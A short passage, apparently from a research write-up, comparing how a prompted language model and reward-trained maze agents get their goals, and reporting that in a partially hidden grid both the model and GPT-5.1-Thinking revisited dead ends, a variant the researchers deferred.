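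This model got its goal differently from reward-trained recurrent agents, which matters when comparing them. Reward in the maze trained Langosco and colleagues' agent to head for the corner, whereas the language model was given its goal in the prompt, and its associations came from earlier training on other material. It could also reread the goal's position at every step. Arghal and colleagues tried hiding parts of the grid until the agent had seen them, which would have made memory matter. The model walked into walls and returned to known dead ends, and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, also returned to dead ends. The researchers left that version for later work because they could not tell whether the failures came from a lack of ability or from not pursuing the goal.
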